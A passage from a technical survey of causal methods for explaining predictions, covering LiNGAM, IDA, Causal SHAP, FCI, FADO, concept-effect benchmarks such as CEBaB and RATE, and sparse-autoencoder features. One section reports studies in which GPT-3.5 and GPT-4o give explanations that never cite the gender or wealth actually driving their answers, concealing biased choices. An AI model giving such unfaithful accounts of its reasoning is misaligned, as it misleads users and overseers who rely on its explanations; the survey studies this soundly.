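This residual has zero correlation with X2, as in any least-squares regression, but it still depends on X2. It is large when X2 is near zero and small when X2 is far from zero. Only the regression in the causal direction leaves a residual that is independent of the explanatory variable.

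*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) traces this asymmetry to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. When the regression runs in the wrong direction, X2 and the residual are both weighted sums of X1 and N. By the theorem, two such sums can be independent only if every component they share is Gaussian. If X1 and N are both Gaussian, regressions in both directions leave independent residuals, and the asymmetry disappears.

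Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, extend the comparison to many variables:

1. Regress every other variable on each candidate in turn, and find the candidate that is independent of all its residuals. It has no causes among the variables, so it goes first in the causal order.
2. Subtract its contribution from the other variables.
3. Repeat with what is left until every variable has a place in the order.
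4. Estimate the strengths of the arrows by regression, using only earlier variables as possible causes.

The method assumes linear relations, a graph without cycles, and non-Gaussian noise terms that are independent of one another. Independent noise terms imply that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. Unlike the PC algorithm, the method does not assume faithfulness. It also avoids a weakness of the original LiNGAM algorithm, which could return a different causal order when the variables were rescaled.

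Ni lists several ways LiNGAM can fail. Noise that is close to Gaussian gives little information about causal direction unless the data set is very large. Hidden common causes and measurement errors add terms that LiNGAM's model omits. If a hidden variable affects both X1 and X2, for example, neither regressing X1 on X2 nor the reverse leaves an independent residual. LiNGAM still returns an order, because it picks the candidate that comes closest to independence. An analyst should therefore test whether the final residuals are independent before trusting the arrows.

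Some later methods allow for hidden causes but need other assumptions. According to *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding* (2024), the BANG method recovers the causal order and effects if no hidden variable affects both a feature and one of its direct causes. Other methods require each hidden variable to affect at least three recorded ones. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (2024) gives graphical conditions for when the data determine a particular effect despite hidden variables.

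Directions can also come from assumptions about the size of the noise. Ni explains that if every noise term has the same variance, data from a linear system determine the graph even when the noise is Gaussian. A variable without causes then has the smallest variance, because every other variable varies with its causes as well as its own noise. But this works only in the original units. Standardising the features, a routine step before training a model, removes this information by giving them all the same variance.

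### Reporting a range of effects

When the data fit several causal graphs (DAGs), an analyst can calculate the effects under each one. IDA (Intervention calculus when the DAG is Absent), a method by Marloes Maathuis and colleagues, does this. As *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the PC algorithm first finds the links and as many directions as it can. IDA then considers the possible ways to direct the remaining links and uses regression to estimate the effects under each, producing a list of possible effects for each feature.

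The three-feature linear system from earlier is a difficult case for IDA because every pair of features has a direct link. With Gaussian noise, the data fit all six causal orders equally well. For each order, regressing the prediction on a feature and everything before it gives that feature's total effect:

| Causal order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 (the true order) | **0.98** | 0.80 | 0 |
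| X1, X3, X2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | **1.18** |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0.50 | **1.10** | 0 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0.50 | **1.10** | 0.84 |
| X3, X1, X2 | −0.03 | 0.80 | **1.15** |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | **1.15** |

Each feature ranks first in at least one row. X3 ranks first in half of the rows, even though the model gives it a weight of zero, because it would affect the prediction through any feature it caused. The rows are possibilities that the data cannot distinguish, and knowledge of the subject may rule out most of them, so the number of rows in which a feature ranks first is not a probability.

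It is better to report the rows than a separate range for each feature, because no graph gives both features their highest values. X1 ranges from −0.03 to 0.98 and X2 from 0.34 to 1.10. An analyst who must choose without further information could compare the smallest effect each feature has in any row, ignoring signs. This cautious measure can give the wrong order. Here it puts X2 first, with 0.34, but the true order puts X1 first.

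The range covers only uncertainty about link directions, not sampling error. It can miss the true value if a hidden common cause exists or if the PC algorithm wrongly deletes a link.

### Causal SHAP

Ng and colleagues combine a learned graph with Shapley values. Their method, Causal SHAP, has four steps:

1. Learn a graph of the features and the outcome with the PC algorithm, and use IDA to estimate the strength of each arrow, averaged over the possible graphs.
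2. Calculate causal Shapley values with the learned graph.
3. Multiply each feature's value by its share of the total causal strength, |W_i| / Σ|W_j|, where W_i is the feature's estimated effect on the outcome.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

In one simulated test, smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and led people to drink more coffee, but coffee had no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP scored coffee at zero, while three versions of SHAP that ignore the graph scored it between 1.8 and 2.0. For smoking and stress, Causal SHAP came closest to the benchmark. But the benchmark consisted of ordinary SHAP values calculated after removing features such as coffee, so it did not measure what an intervention would do. The reported "RMSE" figures match the sum of squared errors for smoking and stress alone, although a true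 root mean square would put the methods in the same order.

The tests on real data used medical records on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. Ng and colleagues added features to a model from most to least important and measured how well it separated patients from other people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and 0.6271, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best competing methods. The differences are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A ranking can also score well by putting predictive features first, whether or not those features cause anything.

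The third step makes the scores hard to interpret. The weights come from effects on the outcome, so coffee would get zero even if a predictor relied heavily on it. In the breakfast example, neither glucose nor carbohydrates affects diabetes, so with the correct graph every W_i is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

The weights also exaggerate differences between features that do affect the outcome. Suppose two independent features contribute 1 and 2 to a prediction, and their effects on the outcome are also 1 and 2. Step 3 multiplies the contributions by 1/3 and 2/3, and step 4 rescales the results to 0.6 and 2.4, so the second feature gets four times as much credit as the first even though it contributed only twice as much.

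Averaging the arrow strengths also hides disagreement between the possible graphs. Ng and colleagues leave uncertain graphs and hidden variables to future work.

### Learning which features cause a prediction

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, allow for hidden common causes. They want to explain image classifiers using features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing, although the classifier receives only pixels. Any list of such features may be incomplete, and an omitted feature may affect both a listed one and the prediction.

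Their method adds the prediction to the table of features and runs FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The user supplies one piece of knowledge, that the prediction does not cause any feature. The result for a feature Z that remains linked to the prediction is one of the following:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z affects the prediction |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z does not affect the prediction, but they share a hidden cause |
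| Z ∘→ Ŷ | Z may affect the prediction, but a hidden cause could explain the link |

Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier that responded only to horizontal and vertical bars, then left horizontal bars off the list of features. Images with horizontal bars were more likely to contain triangles, so triangles were associated with the prediction. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and linked triangles to the prediction only through a hidden cause. From that link, an analyst could infer that the list was missing an important feature.

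They then applied the method to a classifier that sorts birds into nine groups and a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. To see how much the graph depended on chance, they resampled the data, 50 times for the birds and 100 times for the X-rays, and counted how often each feature appeared as a cause or possible cause. The features that appeared most often were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape for the birds, and infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) for pneumonia.

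These results are plausible, but nobody knows the true graphs. The X-ray images were also chosen in a way that would by itself associate the seven features with the diagnosis. The images without pneumonia came from reports with "no findings", so only the pneumonia images could show any of the features.

The method also relies on faithfulness, which a trained predictor can violate. In the breakfast example, the predictor cancels the effect of carbohydrates through glucose, so carbohydrates and the score are independent, though both are correlated with glucose. Given this pattern, FCI would draw arrows from both sides into glucose. Since the score cannot cause glucose, the final link would be G ↔ Ŷ, which wrongly implies that glucose does not affect the score. Suppressor variables in other models can cause the same error.

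Even a correct graph from FCI does not rank the features by effect. The frequency of a link in resampled data measures confidence that the feature is a cause. A small effect can be easy to detect, so its link may appear often. If X1 and X2 are correlated and the model uses both, FCI can only mark each as a possible cause.

### A network trained on simulated systems

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, skip the graph and train a neural network to estimate effects directly from a table of records. FADO stands for Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators. It estimates effects on the outcome, not on the prediction of a particular model. For each feature, the target is

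τ_i = ( E[Y | do(X_i = +1)] − E[Y | do(X_i = −1)] ) / σ_Y

where the features are standardised and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the outcome. The target is thus the change in the outcome when somebody moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

Real tables don't include the true causal effects, so Flaxman and colleagues generated the training data from random structural causal models of 11 kinds. Some were linear, others were non-linear, and some had hidden confounders. Because they knew the equations, they could calculate every effect and train the network to output it. Once trained, the network takes a user's table and estimates the effect of every feature at once.

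On new linear systems with five features, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. With hidden confounders, this fell to 0.74. Estimates based on each feature's plain correlation with the outcome reached 0.62 and 0.60. A separate comparison, on 500 new systems in each setting, included other methods:

| Setting, five features | FADO | LiNGAM | Plain correlation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
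| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 0.98 | **1.00** | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | **0.79** | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Polynomial | **0.98** | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Linear, hidden confounder | **0.83** | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

LiNGAM was almost perfect when its assumptions held, but with Gaussian noise it did worse than plain correlation. SHAP, which explains a model's predictions, did poorly throughout.

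With Gaussian noise, the data don't determine the effects, yet FADO still leads. Flaxman and colleagues explain what the network does in such cases with an example in which a feature X and an outcome Y have a correlation of 0.6. The effect τ is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. The two systems produce identical tables, so the network must give the same answer for both. Because training minimises squared error, the best answer is the average effect over the training systems that could have produced the table. If the two directions are equally common in training, that average is 0.6, which is wrong in both cases.

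If X caused Y in 90% of those training systems, the answer for the same table would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. More records would not bring either answer closer to the truth. A user of FADO therefore relies on assumptions about which systems are common, and the designers made those assumptions when they chose the training data.

FADO made other errors on data from real systems. Flaxman and colleagues used a marketing experiment in which a company randomly chose which customers would receive an e-mail and recorded who visited its website. They added a column containing a noisy copy of the visit data, which could not have caused the visits. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column and −0.01 for the e-mail, although the e-mail's effect measured in the experiment was 0.22. In data from a laboratory light tunnel, where experiments had measured the true effects, FADO's largest estimate was for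 an infrared sensor that had no effect on the outcome.

Flaxman and colleagues also estimated FADO's uncertainty by resampling the records. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect for only 25% of the features that had an effect. Interval width was still a useful warning, because features with wider intervals tended to have larger errors.

To explain a fixed predictor, a user might put its predictions in the outcome column. But the outcomes in the training systems had their own noise, which a fixed predictor's output lacks, so good results on simulated outcomes don't guarantee good results on predictions.

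### Checking whether the top feature survives

An analyst with an uncertain graph can begin with the arrows that are certain. For example, a later event cannot cause an earlier one, and a patient's blood pressure cannot affect their age. Shimizu and colleagues show how to build such knowledge into the search for a causal order. The analyst then lists the doubtful arrows, recalculates the ranking with each one reversed or removed, and checks whether the same feature stays first. If only a few arrows are doubtful, it is worth trying every combination that creates no cycle.

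The LiNGAM package lets an analyst enter a matrix of arrow strengths for each candidate graph while keeping the data and predictor the same. The analyst has to estimate the strengths again for each graph, because reversing an arrow usually changes its strength. If X1 has a standard deviation of 1, X2 has a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.6, the arrow from X1 to X2 has a strength of 1.2, but the reversed arrow has a strength of 0.3. Any other arrows into the two features also need new estimates, because each feature now has different causes. If the analyst is unsure whether an arrow exists, including it is often safer than leaving it out. In tests of causal integrated gradients, extra arrows did little harm.

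Hidden common causes require a different check, because the correlation between two features may be only partly causal. In the two-feature example, let b be the effect of X1 on X2, and let a hidden cause account for the rest of the correlation, 0.6 − b. The total effect of X1 is then 0.5 + 0.8·b, and the total effect of X2 is 0.8. X1 ranks first only if b is greater than 0.375, which means that more than five-eighths of the correlation comes from the effect of X1 on X2. A domain expert may be able to judge whether that is plausible, even without an exact value for b.

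Resampling the records and relearning the graph, as Sani and colleagues did, shows which arrows depend on the chance selection of records. It cannot detect a false assumption, because a hidden common cause can produce the same wrong arrow in every sample.

If the top feature changes when one arrow is reversed, the analyst should report both rankings and name the arrow that decides between them. A small experiment may then show which ranking is right. In the two-feature example, the analyst could raise X1 by one unit in a random half of the cases and compare X2 between the two halves. X1 ranks first if X2 is about 0.6 higher on average in the half where X1 was raised, and X2 ranks first if there is no difference.

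## How are features of texts and images intervened on?

Every intervention so far has changed a number in a column, such as a patient's glucose or a car's weight. A program that processes restaurant reviews or photographs takes words or pixels as input, with no column for a review's tone or the presence of a bicycle. People want to know about concepts like these, the properties they would name when describing the text or image, and one concept may involve many words or thousands of pixels.

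To intervene on a concept in a text or image, someone has to produce a new version in which the concept has changed. The new version may differ in other ways too. For example, someone who makes a complaint friendlier may also make it longer or correct its spelling, and the change in the prediction then combines the effects of all these changes.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat concepts as causes of an image, and the image as the only direct cause of the prediction. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), an image I and a classifier f, they define

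CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The effect of changing one concept while the others keep their values corresponds to a direct effect. Its definition also depends on the process that turns concepts into images, because pasting a car into a photograph and photographing a street with a car in it produce different pixels.

Suppose half of a set of street photographs contain a car. Bicycles appear in 80% of the photographs with a car and 20% of those without. A classifier's score for "bicycle" is 0.85 if there is a bicycle and 0.10 if there isn't, plus 0.05 if there is a car. The average scores are:

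- with a car, 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75
- without a car, 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.25

The gap is 0.50, but erasing the car from any photograph lowers its score by only 0.05. This drop is the causal concept effect. The other 0.45 of the gap comes from the bicycles.

Goyal and colleagues measured both quantities on drawings of a single bar. Networks learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. The researchers could recolour a bar and leave everything else alone, so they knew the true effect:

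| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal concept effect of colour | Gap in average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so any accurate classifier shows a gap of about 0.2 between red and green bars, even if it ignores colour. If the shares were 90% and 10%, the gap would be about 0.8, yet the network trained on such data still ignored colour.

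### Images from a generative model

Nobody can recolour most concepts in a photograph so cleanly. Goyal and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from the code. Theirs also took the concept as a separate input, so they could change the concept and keep the code. They tried two comparisons:

- Generate two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and compare their predictions.
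- Encode a real image, generate a version with the concept switched, and compare its prediction with the prediction for the real image.

To test these, they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, so they again knew the object's true effect on the classifier. That effect was 0.694 when 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers contained the object. Comparing two generated images gave an estimate of 0.651, and comparing a real image with a generated one gave 0.345. The simple difference in average output was 0.841.

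A likely reason for the low figure is that a generated image differs from a real one in more than the concept. For example, it may be blurrier, and the blur may affect the classifier's output. Comparing two generated images largely cancels out such faults because both images share them.

A generator also learns from images in which concepts occur together, so even a much better generator may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect on the prediction, and changing a random label unrelated to the image should have none. A generator that fails probably gives badly wrong estimates, but the estimates may still be wrong if it passes.

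### Reviews rewritten by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) used paid workers to edit texts, because generating the edits automatically was still difficult. The workers took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and changed what each expressed about the food, service, ambiance or noise, while trying to keep everything else the same. For example, changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" turns the opinion of the food from positive to negative, and deleting the mention of lobster makes it unknown. Including the originals, the dataset has 15,089 texts.

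Five other workers then labelled each aspect of each text, and five rated the text overall from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the editor's goal. But many edits changed a large part of the text, so some probably changed the style too.

The ratings made it possible to compare a concept's effect on people with its effect on a model. The model was BERT, a language model from 2018, which Abraham and colleagues had trained to predict the stars. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

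| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects are in the same order in both columns, with food first. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model captured the real effects, although it reacted about 40% more strongly than people to service and ambiance.

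They built the data set mainly to test explanation methods. For each pair of texts, they compared the measured change in the model's output with the change a method estimated without seeing the edited text. A simple baseline did as well as or better than nearly all the published methods. It looked for another real review whose aspects matched those of the edited text, and used the model's output for that review in place of its output for the edited text. One published method, which removes a concept from the model's internal representation, tied with the baseline at estimating the direction of the effects.

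The workers changed one aspect and held the others fixed. *LIBERTy* (2026), a newer benchmark, first passes the change through a structural causal model of the concepts, and a language model then writes the text. If one concept affects another, both change in the new text, so the comparison measures a total effect.

### Rewriting twice

Language models can now do the rewriting cheaply. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) spent about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They wanted to know what drives the scores of reward models, programs that rate a language model's answers so developers can use the ratings to train it.

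GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when its instructions forbid any other change. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that a reward model should ignore, whether a review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o rewrote each review to switch its first letter between a vowel and a consonant, then rewrote the result to switch it back. Two of the reviews received these rewards:

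| Original review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

There are three ways to estimate the effect of starting with a vowel:

- *Compare the originals.* The difference is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which is mostly the effect of the typos.
- *Compare each original with its rewrite.* The differences are −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0, which average −1.0. The first rewrite removed the typos, so their effect is still in the estimate.
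- *Compare each rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite.* The differences are −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, which average −0.05. Neither version has typos.

The last of these is RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Write R for the reward and Re(y, w) for a rewrite of text y that gives the attribute the value w. The estimate is the average over all texts of

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

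R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

Across all the reviews, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates became increasingly negative.

The errors cancel under two assumptions. First, the unintended changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute. Second, the reward is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and whatever rewriting leaves alone, and one that depends on the unintended changes. If the unintended changes contribute e on average, the two versions have average rewards of r(1) + e and r(0) + e, so the difference is r(1) − r(0).

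One of the paper's examples violates the first assumption. When asked to make a helpful summary of anxiety treatments unhelpful, GPT-4o wrote, "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this helpful again, it requested more details because the information was gone. The rewards were 0.164 for the original, 0.047 for the unhelpful version and 0.040 for the second rewrite. RATE therefore estimates the effect of helpfulness for this text as −0.007, compared with 0.117 from a single rewrite. Averaging over more texts would not remove this kind of error, because a rewriter loses information when it makes a text less helpful and can't recover it in the second rewrite.

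Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Simply comparing the original texts gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of this simple comparison. Developers had designed one of the models to be less biased towards long answers than an earlier model, and RATE showed a smaller improvement than the simple comparison did. Lost information may explain some of the gap between the two measures for helpfulness.

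The effect of length also depends on what the rewriter adds. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers often contain more real information, so part of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate. Telling the rewriter to add padding is a different intervention from telling it to add detail, so an analyst who reports "the effect of length" should include the instruction. Some texts don't have the attribute being changed. When GPT-4o was told to give a neutral question about folding clothes a positive tone and then a negative one, it produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

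### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Researchers can also edit inputs to check a language model's explanation of its own answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. The model's explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

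Their method extends this check to every concept in a question:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed.
2. The model under study answers each version 50 times.
3. The causal effect of a concept is the average distance between the answers to the edited versions and the answers to the original, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same.
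4. The second model also counts how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and the rates at which explanations cite them. A statistical model pools information across questions, because each question has only a few concepts.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were at a bake sale, and one of them asked for help with measurements. Asked which man was generally incompetent, GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined. In its explanations, it always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. The plain correlation for the question's three concepts is −0.50, and pooling changed it to −0.34.

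When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Its explanations had given the question's ambiguity as the reason for not choosing, but the question was just as ambiguous without the wealth. The researchers attribute the change to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements that involve social groups.

They calculated overall scores from 30 questions on social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges are 90% credible intervals:

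| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, and all three models are now old. A model with a high score can still have a serious fault. GPT-3.5 scored highest on social bias, but its explanations concealed biased choices more often than GPT-4o's did. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

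Several papers from 2026 continue this work. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* uses Matton and colleagues' measure to evaluate a method that limits which concepts can influence a model's answer, without retraining. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tests whether ten open-weight models can edit a text to reverse their own prediction. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, the language model under study identifies the concepts and writes many edited texts, and the method uses these texts to build a causal graph of the concepts and the prediction. Different models used similar concepts on artificial tasks but different concepts on natural texts.

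### Features inside the network

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and intervene on the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents this activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. The model computes these features from the text, so they are not inputs, and an intervention changes them partway through the calculation.

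In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP, the software for Shapley values, identifies the internal features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. SHAP needs a prediction to explain, so they trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the features to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and applied SHAP to the probe.

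Xie and Al-Moubayed removed or strengthened one feature inside GPT-2, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. A probe may use a feature that GPT-2's later layers don't use, so a SHAP score can correctly describe the feature's effect on the probe without matching its measured effect on GPT-2.

The match was poor. The table gives rank correlations with the effects of strengthening each of 116 features, for a linear probe:

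| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| The probe's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The weights did better than SHAP on direction, probably because of how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP scores. In a linear model such as this probe, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in a reference sample. They averaged these SHAP values over 2,000 sentences and kept their signs, so the positive and negative differences nearly cancel. The sign of the remainder depends largely on which sentences were in the two samples. SHAP scores for single sentences, where nothing cancels, did better on direction than the averaged scores, but the correlation was still only about 0.14.

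When the probe was non-linear, SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but not with the measured effects. So an analyst can't confirm a ranking by showing that another attribution method gives a similar one.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to see whether SHAP would find the features whose activity changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, but only 0.52 when they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.
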